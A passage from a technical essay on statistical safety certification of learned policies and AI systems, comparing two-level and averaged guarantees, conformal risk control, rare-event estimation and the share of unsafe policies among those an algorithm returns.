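The wrong calculation and the worst case of the right one both give an average of about 50 catastrophes per 1,000 episodes. In the worst case, however, nearly all of the catastrophes occur in the 5% of deployments where every episode fails.

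Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, calculate how much this clustering matters. If a system's failure probability is uncertain and has mean q, its chance of surviving t uses lies between (1 − q)^t and 1 − q. The lower bound applies if the failure probability is known to be q, and the upper bound applies if the system has probability q of always failing and otherwise never fails. In one of their examples, one system has a mean failure probability of one in 10,000, with little uncertainty, and another has a mean of one in 100 but almost certainly either always fails or never does. The second system is more likely to survive 1,000 uses, with probability close to 0.99 compared with 0.905 for the first.

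Strigini and Wright study systems whose first failure ends their service. Clustering looks less attractive when one policy goes to many people. If 1,000 patients share a policy trained on one data set, there may be a 5% chance that all of them get an unsafe policy. If each patient has a policy trained on their own records, up to 50 of them on average get an unsafe one, but it is very unlikely that all of them do. A manufacturer or regulator might reasonably prefer separate policies, even though the expected number of patients with an unsafe policy is the same.

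The argument about passing and then failing also applies to longer use. In *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) derive the worst case for a single fault. By their formula, a policy has at most a 25% chance of passing n clean runs and then having at least one catastrophe in the next n episodes. Over the next 10n episodes, the chance can reach 72%. To keep it below 1% over 1,000 episodes, the candidate needs about 37,000 clean runs. These probabilities are calculated over all cases, including those where the candidate fails its test, so the risk among policies that pass may be higher.

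### How many clean runs does a rare harm require?

By the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound, n clean runs certify a catastrophe probability of τ if (1 − τ)ⁿ ≤ δ, or approximately

> n ≥ ln(1/δ) / τ

For δ = 0.05 the logarithm is almost exactly 3, hence the *rule of three*: after n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the probability is about 3/n. The exact numbers are:

| Catastrophe probability to certify | δ = 5% | δ = 1% | δ = 0.1% |
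|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |

Halving τ doubles the number of runs needed, while dividing δ by fifty multiplies it by only 2.3. The usual 95% confidence level is therefore a poor choice for a user who cares about the next episode, since δ makes up most of the total and can be reduced with relatively few extra runs.

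The same data can yield very different bounds. The 2,995 clean runs certify 0.1% at 95% confidence, which gives a combined bound of 0.051. They also certify 0.23% at 99.9% confidence, which gives 0.0033. The bound 1/(en) is 0.00012. The test, data and returned policy are the same in all three calculations, but the first two use less of what we know about the test.

### Attempts to certify rare failures

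For self-driving cars, the amount of testing required quickly becomes impractical. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) cites estimates that US drivers cover 530,000 miles between police-reported crashes and 100 million miles between fatal ones. By the rule of three, a new system would need about 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, or 300 million without a fatal one, to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. Morton and colleagues use a Bayesian criterion instead, which lets a manufacturer count earlier evidence toward the requirement. They acknowledge that intervals based on such prior beliefs may not have the stated coverage.

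Simulation can reduce the amount of driving needed to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that make dangerous disturbances more frequent in the simulator and then correct for the higher frequency with importance sampling. The estimate depends on a model of how often those disturbances occur on real roads.

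For language models, a run may be a single response to a harmful request. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a benchmark needs 299 prompts to keep false certification below 5% when the harm rate is 1%. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough. For rarer harms, Kaur calculates that even a clean result on 100,000 prompts would not halve the odds that the harm rate is p rather than p/2 once p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. An audit of eight evaluation suites found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

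Kaur proposes a more discriminating test as a remedy. In an illustrative calculation, an attack succeeds on 90% of attempts against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one. A single failed attempt is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. The arithmetic seems right, but it requires knowing both success rates, and measuring the second requires a model already known to be safe.

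*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) fixes one prompt and studies only the randomness of the response. Ordinary sampling often produces no harmful responses, so the lower bound on the probability of harm is zero. The paper's algorithm instead searches for harmful responses and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. This sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a lower bound that holds with certainty, without any δ. A sum above a given limit proves that the model breaks the limit, but a low sum doesn't prove that the model meets it, because the search may have missed some harmful responses.

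Several recent methods estimate probabilities too small to measure by direct sampling. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a one-in-a-billion failure could still happen many times if more than a billion people run AI agents continuously. A billion independent runs would have a 63% chance of at least one such failure, and certifying the rate by direct sampling would take 3 billion runs without a failure. The paper's method uses importance sampling instead.

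In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but keep shifting effort toward unfinished responses that look likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ and breaks each into a product of larger probabilities. Nazeri and colleagues object that earlier estimates of rare harm had no accuracy guarantees.

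A developer who repairs each failure found in testing instead needs to know how likely an unseen kind of failure is. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) shows that with n possible kinds, the expected probability of meeting an unseen one after t samples is at most n/(et), the same expression as Bishop's. No such general limit exists when there are infinitely many kinds. A useful bound for AI agents therefore has to come from the test results.

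*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a betting method to bound the chance that the next session brings a new kind of failure. The developer can check the bound after every session and stop testing once it is below a chosen limit ε. With probability at least 1−α, the chance of a new kind of failure is then below ε. This guarantee also has two levels of probability, so the overall chance that the next session brings a new kind of failure is at most α + (1−α)ε. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than the classic estimator, even a version that allows only one look at the data. The bound excludes repeats of known failures, so it is useful only if the repairs work.

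In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what a clean record implies about many attempts. They reanalyze a published evaluation of a dangerous four-step task, in which two Gemini models each failed all ten runs at every step. If all steps are equally hard, this record puts the success rate per step at no more than about 8.8%, with 97.5% confidence. The chance of passing all four steps would then be at most 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000. An evaluator who tested only complete runs would need about 61,000 failures to establish the same bound.

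How far this goes depends on what the agent loses when it fails. To keep the chance of completing the task below 1%, the record covers 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, the record covers only 10. (Each try at a single step counts as one attempt.)

The multiplication also requires that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely than the tests indicated. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample in which a hidden condition determines whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds or every attempt fails. If the condition is favorable in 8.8% of campaigns, the agent completes the task in that same 8.8%, about 1,500 times the rate the multiplication gives.

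## What changes when both kinds of randomness are averaged together?

The bound on a catastrophe in the next episode starts from a two-level guarantee and then averages over data and trajectories. An algorithm can also control this average directly. An *averaged guarantee* has the form

> E over D and H [ C(H) ] ≤ α

where H is a trajectory of the returned policy a(D) and α is the highest average cost the user will accept. Averaging over H first turns the left side into E over D [ J(a(D)) ], the mean expected cost over all data sets. A two-level guarantee limits how many data sets lead to a J above τ. An averaged guarantee limits the mean of J, so very good policies from some data sets can offset very bad ones from others.

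### Two algorithms with the same average

Suppose an episode's cost is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. For every data set, Algorithm A returns a policy with a 5% risk of harm in each episode. Algorithm B returns a harmless policy on 95% of data sets, and on the remaining 5% it returns a policy that causes harm in every episode.

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| J on 95% of data sets | 0.05 | 0 |
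| J on the other 5% | 0.05 | 1 |
| Average of J | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Averaged guarantee, α = 0.05 | met | met |
| Two-level guarantee, τ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 | met | broken |
| Two-level guarantee, τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 | broken | met |

The averaged guarantee treats the two algorithms as equally good. The two-level guarantee separates them, but which one passes depends on τ and δ.

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) describes an algorithm much like B. The algorithm has to give a set that contains an unknown number with probability 1−α. It gives the set of all numbers in a fraction 1−α of cases and the empty set in the rest, so its average probability is exactly on target but its predictions are useless. Liang and colleagues therefore average the size of the gap between the target and the actual probability given the past data. For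 α = 0.05, this algorithm's average gap is 0.095.

### Converting one guarantee into the other

Suppose that costs lie between 0 and B and that a two-level guarantee holds. As in the single-episode bound, the worst case is J = B on a fraction δ of data sets and J = τ on the rest, so

> E over D [ J(a(D)) ] ≤ (1 − δ)τ + δB = τ + δ(B − τ)

With B = 1 and τ = δ = 0.05, the average is at most 0.0975. To keep the average at or below 0.05, a user could set τ to 0.04 and δ to about 0.01.

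In the other direction, Markov's inequality applies to J as it varies between data sets:

> Pr over D ( J(a(D)) > t ) ≤ α / t

With α = 0.05, J could exceed 10% on half of all data sets, and the inequality is uninformative for t ≤ 0.05. A user who wants J to be at most 10% with 95% confidence would need α = 0.005.

The bound from each conversion is attained in the worst case, but converting to the other form and back gives a much weaker guarantee. An average of 0.05 becomes a two-level guarantee with some t and δ = 0.05/t, which implies an average of at most t + δ(1 − t). Even with the best choice, t ≈ 0.22, this bound is about 0.40.

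### Tolerance limits

These conversions allow for the worst possible algorithm. For some simple procedures, statisticians know exactly how the risk varies between data sets.

Suppose an engineer measures the cost of n runs of a fixed policy and uses the largest as a limit for future runs. If ties are impossible, the next run is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1, so it exceeds the limit with probability 1/(n + 1), averaged over both the data set and the next run. With 19 runs, this is 5%. But once the engineer has the 19 costs, the limit is fixed, and so is the true rate at which future runs exceed it. This rate is above ε whenever all 19 costs fall in the lower 1 − ε of the distribution, which has probability (1 − ε)¹⁹. The true rate is therefore above 10% for 13.5% of data sets, and above 14.6% for 5% of them. To keep it at or below 5% with 95% confidence, the engineer needs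 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires at least 59 runs, about three times as many as the averaged guarantee.

Statisticians distinguished these two kinds of *tolerance region* long before anyone applied them to reinforcement learning. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) traces the simplest kind to a 1941 paper by Samuel Wilks.

Control engineers use the same pair of parameters in the *scenario approach*. They choose a controller's settings so that it meets its requirements in N randomly sampled scenarios, such as gusts of wind hitting an aircraft. If N is large enough, then with confidence 1−β over the samples, the controller violates its requirements in a new scenario with probability at most ε. Here ε corresponds to τ, and β to δ. For a convex problem with a single setting to choose, the condition on N is (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, the same formula as for the tolerance limit.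 More settings require more scenarios. As with clean runs, increasing the confidence requires relatively few extra samples. With ε = 5%, reducing β from 5% to one in a million raises the required N only from 59 to 270.

### When a small calibration set is enough

*Conformal prediction* extends tolerance limits to predictions about individual cases. In the version that Vovk studies, a program learns to score how well each possible label fits a case. It then scores held-out *calibration* examples with their true labels. For a new case, it outputs every label except those whose scores fall in the lowest fraction ε of the calibration scores. The score of the new case's true label is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores, so the program omits the true label with probability at most ε, averaged over the calibration data and the new case.

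Vovk proved that the same procedure also satisfies a two-level guarantee. With probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, its error rate is at most

> ε + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For ε = δ = 5% and 999 calibration examples, this bound is 8.9%, and a more precise version gives 6.2%. In a test on spam detection with ε = 5%, the measured error rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% over eight random splits of the data, partly because errors were measured on a finite test set. The average error rate was 9.1% for spam and 3.6% for legitimate email. Neither form of guarantee rules out such a difference, because both average over new cases.

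Vovk concludes that users with little data must accept the averaged guarantee, while those with more data automatically get the two-level guarantee. This doesn't extend to every method with an averaged guarantee. According to *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022), no comparable finite-sample results were known for other distribution-free prediction methods.

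### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* replaces the missing label with any bounded cost. The user has a setting θ that makes a system more cautious as it rises. For example, a medical chatbot could delete every claim in which its confidence is below θ, with a cost of 1 if any false claim remains in the answer. Given n calibration examples, the method picks the lowest θ for which

> ( sum of the n costs at θ + B ) / ( n + 1 ) ≤ α

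The extra B stands for the unknown loss on the next example, which could be as large as B. With 99 calibration answers, B = 1 and α = 0.05, the chatbot may leave false claims in up to four of those answers. A two-level test of one fixed θ, with τ = δ = 0.05, would allow only one such answer.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a short proof. If θ were chosen with the next example's true loss included, the average loss over all n + 1 examples would be at most α. Each example is equally likely to be the next one, so the next example's expected loss would also be at most α. The real method uses B instead of the true loss, so its θ is at least as high, and a higher θ can't increase the loss.

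The last step fails if more caution sometimes raises the loss. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyze an example in which every setting except the most cautious has the same unacceptable risk, and losses are independent across settings. Suppose there are 100 such settings with a true risk of 10%, and again 99 calibration examples and α = 0.05. Each bad setting looks acceptable on about 2.5% of calibration sets, so at least one looks acceptable on 92% of the sets. The method picks the first setting that looks acceptable, and its average risk is about 9.2%. Testing many candidates on the same data causes the same problem for a Seldonian algorithm.

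Aldirawi and colleagues show that if the most cautious setting is safe on average, the average cost can exceed α by only a limited amount. With 100 settings and costs between 0 and 1, this excess is at most 0.056 for 1,000 calibration examples and 0.018 for 10,000. Angelopoulos instead relies on the stability of the resulting risk, a form of algorithmic stability.

Two related methods give two-level guarantees. *Risk-controlling prediction sets* chooses θ so that, with high probability over the calibration data, the expected cost is at or below the limit. *Learn Then Test* tests a separate hypothesis for each setting of θ, so it also works when more caution can raise the cost.

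### Conformal Policy Control, step by step

*Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster and colleagues, applies this idea to policies. Its control parameter limits how far a new policy may depart from a safe one:

1. Run a safe policy, whose true expected cost is assumed to be at most α, and record its actions and their costs. Set some of the records aside for calibration.
2. Train a new policy by any method.
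3. Choose a cap κ. Give each action a probability proportional to the smaller of two numbers, the new policy's probability and κ times the safe policy's probability.
4. Starting from the lowest κ, use importance sampling to estimate the capped policy's expected cost from the calibration records. Add the worst possible cost B for the next action, with the largest weight that action could have. Raise κ until the total would exceed α, and keep the last value that passed.
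5. Run the capped policy by *rejection sampling*. Draw an action from the new policy and accept it with probability κ × (safe probability) / (new probability), or always if this is above 1. After a rejection, draw again.

An action can be a whole sequence, such as a language model's response. The table applies the method to a single dose. The risks of harm are invented, at 2% for a small dose and 20% for a large one.

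| Policy | Small dose | Large dose | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 90% | 10% | 3.8% |
| Capped, κ = 1 | 83% | 17% | 5.0% |
| Capped, κ = 2 | 71% | 29% | 7.1% |
| New policy | 50% | 50% | 11% |

If the user accepts a 5% risk, a safety test with enough data would reject the new policy and keep the patient on the safe one. Conformal Policy Control would instead move part of the way toward the new policy, up to κ = 1 with unlimited data and less far with a small sample. At κ = 1, rejection sampling accepts every small dose the new policy proposes and one in five large doses. The cap κ also limits the importance weights, so a recorded large dose has a weight of 1.7 at κ = 1, compared with 5 under the new policy.

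Prinster and colleagues prove that the average cost is at most

> α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when a different record is left out of the calibration. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.24, so a user has to know ε to know the actual guarantee. The proof also requires exact importance weights, which are too expensive to compute. The implementation treats all earlier policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples, so in practice the guarantee is approximate, like that of a quasi-Seldonian algorithm.

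### What the experiments found

The first experiment tests a version of conformal risk control and doesn't involve a policy. Prinster and colleagues took GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to nearly 5,000 medical questions, which GPT-4o had split into single claims, and deleted the low-confidence claims. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. Deleting a true claim raises this share, so the standard method's proof doesn't apply. Their version starts from the most cautious threshold, tries less cautious ones in turn, and stops before the first one that fails.

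They tried 20 limits on the share of false claims, from 0.5% to 10%, and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the data. The average share stayed at or below every limit. Their method also kept at least as many true claims as Learn Then Test, and often many more, because Learn Then Test's two-level guarantee needs a wider margin. GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled the claims as true or false by comparing them with reference answers, so its mistakes affect the measured rates.

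The other experiments do control a policy:

- A program chose which records to learn from in three data sets, on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. The researchers added an artificial constraint and allowed 20% of choices to violate it. The capped policy met this limit over ten rounds, and in some cases the program's predictions were more accurate than without the cap.
- A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, in a test problem that imitates protein design. Without a cap, the share of unusable sequences rose to over 80%. The cap kept it under control, and limits above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no cap at all, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.
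- In a two-dimensional search problem with a 40% limit, an existing method exceeded the limit at all three of the settings tried. With the cap, violations stayed well below 40%, and the results were about as good or better.

A limit of 60% makes sense for failed laboratory designs but not for injured patients, so these experiments provide little evidence about rare, serious harm. The medical results are also averages over splits, so they support an averaged guarantee but don't show how often a single calibration set led to a cost above α.

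Prinster and colleagues compare their guarantee with the Seldonian one, describing high-probability bounds as more conservative but as offering "protection against worst-case outcomes", and bounds on the average as tighter but permitting occasional violations. Algorithms A and B support their conclusion that neither guarantee dominates, but the description overstates the protection that high-probability bounds offer. However small τ is, a two-level guarantee with δ = 0.05 allows 5% of data sets to produce a policy that always causes harm, whereas an averaged guarantee with α = 0.01 allows at most 1% to do so.

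### One deployment or many

Suppose 1,000 clinics each train a dosing policy on their own patients' records. If the records are independent and the clinics treat similar numbers of patients, the overall rate of harm will be close to the average of J over data sets. An averaged guarantee with α = 5% limits this rate to about 5%, while a two-level guarantee with τ = δ = 5% limits it only to about 9.75%. A health authority that wants to limit total harm should therefore ask for the averaged guarantee.

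If all 1,000 clinics instead share one policy trained on one data set, the overall rate of harm will be close to that policy's own J. Better policies from other data sets can't compensate, because no clinic uses them. *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability* (2026) notes that an analyst sees only one realization of the data and would prefer a statement that holds for it. Exact statements of this kind usually require further assumptions, but a two-level guarantee at least limits how often the data lead to a bad policy.

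Prinster and colleagues call the averaged guarantee natural for deciding whether a policy is safe to deploy across a population. This is convincing if each patient's policy is trained on separate data. If everyone shares one policy, averaging over a large population evens out the differences between patients but not the randomness in the single data set used to train it.

Even with a single deployment, the averaged guarantee suits someone who cares only about the expected number of injuries, not whether they are clustered, because it limits that number. It also needs less data, 19 runs rather than 59. But a regulator may reasonably consider 1,000 simultaneous injuries more than 20 times as bad as 50, since they could overwhelm hospitals and leave no unaffected group to reveal the fault. For a single widely used policy, a two-level guarantee with a very small δ is the better choice.

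## How often is a returned policy unsafe?

A physician who receives a new policy knows that the algorithm didn't return NSF. But the probability δ is a share of all data sets, including those for which the algorithm did return NSF. The share of unsafe policies among those returned can be much larger than δ.

### What δ is a share of

Because NSF counts as safe, the algorithm makes an error only if it returns a policy and that policy is unsafe. Chittepu and colleagues write the error this way in their proof, as a joint event in which the candidate passes the test and is unsafe. The guarantee limits the probability of this joint event to δ. Let r be the probability that the algorithm returns a new policy at all. Dividing by r gives

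> Pr( unsafe | returned ) ≤ min( 1, δ / r )

With δ = 0.05 and NSF on 90% of data sets, r is 0.1 and the bound is 0.5, so up to half of the policies that users receive could be unsafe. If r is at most δ, the bound is 1, so every policy that users receive could be unsafe.

Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, proves the same bound for procedures that either certify a decision rule or abstain. The proof that the bound can't be improved when r ≤ δ uses a procedure that ignores the data. A version for dosing would randomly return a known dangerous policy 5% of the time and NSF otherwise. This satisfies the constraint for δ = 0.05, although every policy it returns is dangerous. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge a milder case in their supplement, calling an algorithm that always returns NSF "trivially Seldonian".

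The joint and conditional rates are close only if the algorithm nearly always returns a policy. In the 30 trials Chittepu and colleagues ran, every candidate passed, so the two rates were the same.

A paper can set out to limit one of these rates and prove a limit on the other. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that samples a language model's answer to a question several times, then gives the most common answer or refuses. The stated goal is to limit the error rate among answered questions. The theorem limits the probability that the rule answers and is wrong, which the paper acknowledges is a different quantity. If the rule refused half of all questions, a 5% limit on that probability would allow 10% of its answers to be wrong.

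### When no candidate is safe

If the baseline is already so good that every candidate the search can find is worse, every returned policy is unsafe. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% makes the algorithm return a policy less often, but every policy it does return is still unsafe.

Statisticians face this problem when they test many hypotheses at once. In a safety test, the null hypothesis is that the candidate is unsafe, and returning the candidate means rejecting that hypothesis. *Error-rate and decision-theoretic methods of multiple testing* points out that if all the null hypotheses are true, every rejection is an error, so no procedure can guarantee that the proportion of errors among rejections stays below a chosen level.

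### A calculation with a base rate

Usually some candidates are safe. Suppose the search proposes an unsafe candidate on 90% of data sets, and these candidates pass 5% of the time, the most that δ = 0.05 allows. On the other 10% of data sets the candidate is safe, but it passes only 20% of the time because there is little data. Out of 1,000 data sets:

| Candidate | Data sets | Returned | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|
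| Unsafe | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Safe | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 65 | 935 |

The algorithm meets its safety guarantee because it returns an unsafe policy on only 4.5% of data sets. But of the 65 policies it returns, 45 (69%) are unsafe.

The same effect occurs in screening for rare diseases. The *positive predictive value* of a diagnostic test is the share of its positive results that are correct, and it depends on how common the disease is as well as on the quality of the test. Here, a "positive" result means that a candidate passes the safety test, and the "disease" is being safe. The test correctly rejects 95% of unsafe candidates, yet its positive predictive value is only 31%. The choice of δ affects how often unsafe candidates pass, but it doesn't determine how many candidates are unsafe.

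In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis used the same arithmetic to argue that most published research findings are false. If few of the hypotheses a field tests are true, and its studies are too small to detect most of the true ones, false positives at the usual 5% level can outnumber real discoveries. Ioannidis also allowed for bias, which turns negative results into positive ones, as undercoverage does in a safety test.

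A stricter δ reduces the unsafe share only modestly, because it also rejects more safe candidates. If the cost estimates are normally distributed, lowering δ from 5% to 1% in this example reduces the pass rate of safe candidates from 20% to about 6%. The unsafe share falls from 69% to 58%, and the algorithm returns 15 policies per 1,000 data sets instead of 65. Keeping δ at 5% and using four times as much test data raises the pass rate of safe candidates to 48% and lowers the unsafe share to 48%.

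Even a perfect test would have to return NSF most of the time here. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that a system with a base error rate μ can keep errors among its outputs at or below α only if it refuses at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of cases. With μ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this minimum is 89%. To get more policies without more errors, a user needs a better search, which would lower μ.

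### Why the real share may be lower

The example is pessimistic because it assumes every unsafe candidate passes 5% of the time. With an accurate bound, only a candidate just over the limit τ passes that often. A candidate whose expected cost is one standard error above τ passes about 0.4% of the time, and one two standard errors above passes about 0.01% of the time. If all 900 unsafe candidates were one standard error over the limit, about four would pass instead of 45, and 16% of the candidates that passed would be unsafe. Hoeffding's inequality has wider margins, so unsafe candidates would pass even less often.

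The search should also propose fewer unsafe candidates than the example assumes, because it looks for policies that it predicts will pass the safety test. In their supplement, Thomas and colleagues make this prediction more cautious by doubling the margin used in the t-test. If the cost estimate from the training part is correct, a candidate that barely meets this stricter requirement passes the real test about 95% of the time.

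Two effects can make a returned policy more likely to be unsafe. First, the search overfits when data are scarce, which is also when the algorithm returns few policies. Second, the best-performing policy is often close to the safety limit. Thomas and colleagues observe that, with large amounts of data, their regression algorithms tend to settle on solutions just inside the limit. A candidate just outside it passes the safety test almost 5% of the time.

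A policy that barely exceeds the safety limit does little more harm than one that just meets it. If the limit is hypoglycemia on 10% of days, a policy that causes it on 10.1% of days counts as unsafe, but few physicians would worry about the difference. The share of returned policies that are unsafe doesn't show how far they exceed the limit, so a user should ask about both.

### What the 2019 plots show

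The classification and insulin experiments in *Science* have separate plots for how often each algorithm returned a new solution and how often it returned an unsafe one. The second plot shows the joint rate, which is the fraction of all trials in which the algorithm returned a new solution and that solution was unsafe. Dividing this rate by the first, at the same amount of data, gives the share of returned solutions that were unsafe.

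This matters when comparing algorithms. The standard classifiers in the study always returned a solution, so their failure rate is already a rate among returned solutions. With little data, the Seldonian algorithms fail less often partly because they return NSF. NSF is intended to prevent failures this way, but that part of the advantage is not evidence about the classifiers users would receive.

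In the insulin study, the Seldonian algorithm returned no unsafe policy in 200 trials at any amount of data, so the observed failure rate among returned policies is zero. The evidence for that rate is weaker than 200 trials suggest, because only trials that returned a new policy count towards it. If the algorithm returned a new policy in 10% of trials at some amount of data, only 20 policies count. With 95% confidence, 20 safe policies out of 20 put the failure rate among returned policies below about 14%. The joint rate is the chance that a trial returns an unsafe policy, and 200 trials without one put it below 1.5% at the same confidence. The 1.5% bound applies to both rates only at amounts of data where the algorithm returned a new policy in every trial.

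### Measured error rates among certificates

Balaji measured both rates for *verifiers*, programs that score a language model's written reasoning so that a user can accept high-scoring solutions. The procedure uses graded solutions to choose a score threshold, then either certifies, with δ = 10%, that the error rate among accepted solutions is at most α, or abstains. Balaji simulated 20,000 calibration sets in each of several settings with known true error rates.

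In one setting, the standard procedure issued a certificate on 56% of calibration sets, and only 0.3% of these certificates were wrong. In another, with half as many graded solutions and a stricter target, it issued a certificate on 0.4% of sets, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. The procedure looked very safe by the usual measure, the failure rate over all calibration sets, which was at most 0.3% in every setting. Most wrong certificates were near misses, with a true error rate typically 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms.

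Balaji also proposes a procedure that abstains less. In a third setting, the standard procedure issued certificates on 0.5% of calibration sets, and 52% of those certificates were wrong. The new procedure issued certificates on 12% of sets and was wrong on 2.2% of all sets, or about 18% of its certificates. A user who compared only the overall failure rates (about 0.3% and 2.2%) would choose the standard procedure, although its certificates were much less reliable.

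*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) certifies training data for reinforcement learning. The method starts with a pool of recorded trajectories, some of which are unsafe because they exceed a cost budget. A program learns from comparisons of short clips to score whole trajectories, and the method keeps those that score above a threshold. It uses 200 trajectories labelled safe or unsafe to certify, with δ = 0.1, that at most 25% of the kept trajectories are unsafe, or it refuses to certify them. A new policy then learns to imitate the kept trajectories.

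They repeated the calibration 2,000 times for each combination of task, random seed and number of labels. The highest rate of false certification was 0.078, within the permitted 0.1. They state clearly that this is the probability of certifying *and* being wrong, and they report the rate among certified cases separately. The table gives their results for six simulated robot tasks with 200 labels, with the bound δ/r added:

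| Task | Certificate issued (r) | Issued and wrong | Wrong among those issued | Bound δ/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% | 15% |
| Walker2d | 49% | 0.2% | under 1% | 20% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 4.2% | 13% | 30% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% | 42% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |

HalfCheetah and PointGoal2 have the same false-certification rate, 4.7%, but one in five certificates is wrong for HalfCheetah, compared with all of them for PointGoal2. PointGoal2 and Ant are real examples of the extreme case, because too many of even the highest-scoring trajectories in their pools are unsafe.

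A user with a single calibration sample can't observe r directly. Haroon and Fleming estimate it from the labels already collected, take a cautiously low value and divide δ by it. They checked the resulting bound in 40 combinations of task and seed. It was high enough in all 24 where the method issued a certificate at least 10% of the time. It was high enough in only one of the other 16, because their estimate of r was too high when certificates were rare, which is also when a certificate is most likely to be wrong.

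They also estimated the chance of error directly from the sample that had produced the certificate. The estimates averaged 4%, while the true rate averaged 43%. The method issues a certificate when the sample looks cleaner than the pool, so an error estimate from that same sample is too low.

These certificates concern the training data, and data that meets the safety target doesn't guarantee a safe policy. In a task called Swimmer, the method didn't issue a certificate and fell back on a cautious selection. Only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well within the 25% target, but the policy trained on them had an average cost of about 59, against a limit of 20.

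### Marginal and selective deployment risk

Could an algorithm limit the error rate among returned policies directly? Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, study this question for predictions. For each new case, a system either uses a model's output (ψ = 1) or abstains (ψ = 0), and using a bad output causes a loss L between 0 and 1. They define two risks over a batch of m cases:

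> marginal deployment risk = E[ L × ψ ]
>
> selective deployment risk = E[ total loss of the cases used / number of cases used ]

In the second formula, a batch in which the system uses no outputs counts as zero. The marginal risk extends the joint error to graded losses. With 1,000 cases, a 5% limit on the marginal risk allows an expected total loss of up to 50, whether the system uses 1,000 outputs or 65. A 5% limit on the selective risk would allow a total loss of only about 3 if the system regularly used 65. Bai and Jin recommend the marginal risk for users with a fixed limit on total harm, and the selective risk for those who want to use only low-risk outputs.

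Their method gives each case an *e-value*, a non-negative number E constructed so that L × E averages at most 1, where L is the loss. A large E is therefore evidence that the loss is small. To keep the marginal risk at or below α, the system uses every output with E ≥ 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. To limit the selective risk to the same level, it may use k outputs only if each has E ≥ m/(αk), where m is the number of cases. With 1,000 cases and α = 5%, this threshold is 20 if the system uses all the outputs and 200 if it uses only 100.

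With a single case, m and k are both 1, and the two requirements are the same. So are the two risks, since abstaining counts as zero in both. Controlling the selective risk therefore adds nothing to the ordinary guarantee for one hospital deciding on one policy. The selective risk approaches the error rate among used outputs only as the number of cases grows. Bai and Jin note that this conditional rate is hard to control with finite data and no model of how the data arise.

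The basic method also requires *exchangeable* cases, meaning that the old and new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order, and the losses of the old cases must be known. For policies, this would require many earlier candidates from similar problems and a good estimate of each one's true expected cost. A manufacturer that adjusts insulin pumps for thousands of patients might collect such records, but only if it also found out how the rejected candidates would have performed.

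Another approach is to estimate the base rate. *Posterior consistency of Dirichlet mixtures of beta densities* (2008) describes statistician John Storey's *positive false discovery rate*, the expected share of rejections that are false, given at least one rejection. It treats each null hypothesis as true with some fixed probability, which can be estimated from many tests. The p-value of a safety test is the smallest δ at which the candidate would have passed. For unsafe candidates right at the limit, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while safe candidates rarely have large ones. If 450 of a manufacturer's 1,000 tests gave p-values above 0.5, about 900 of the candidates were probably unsafe. About 45 of those would pass at δ = 0.05, so if 65 candidates passed, roughly 69% of them were unsafe. Candidates well over the limit have p-values close to 1, which makes this estimate too high.

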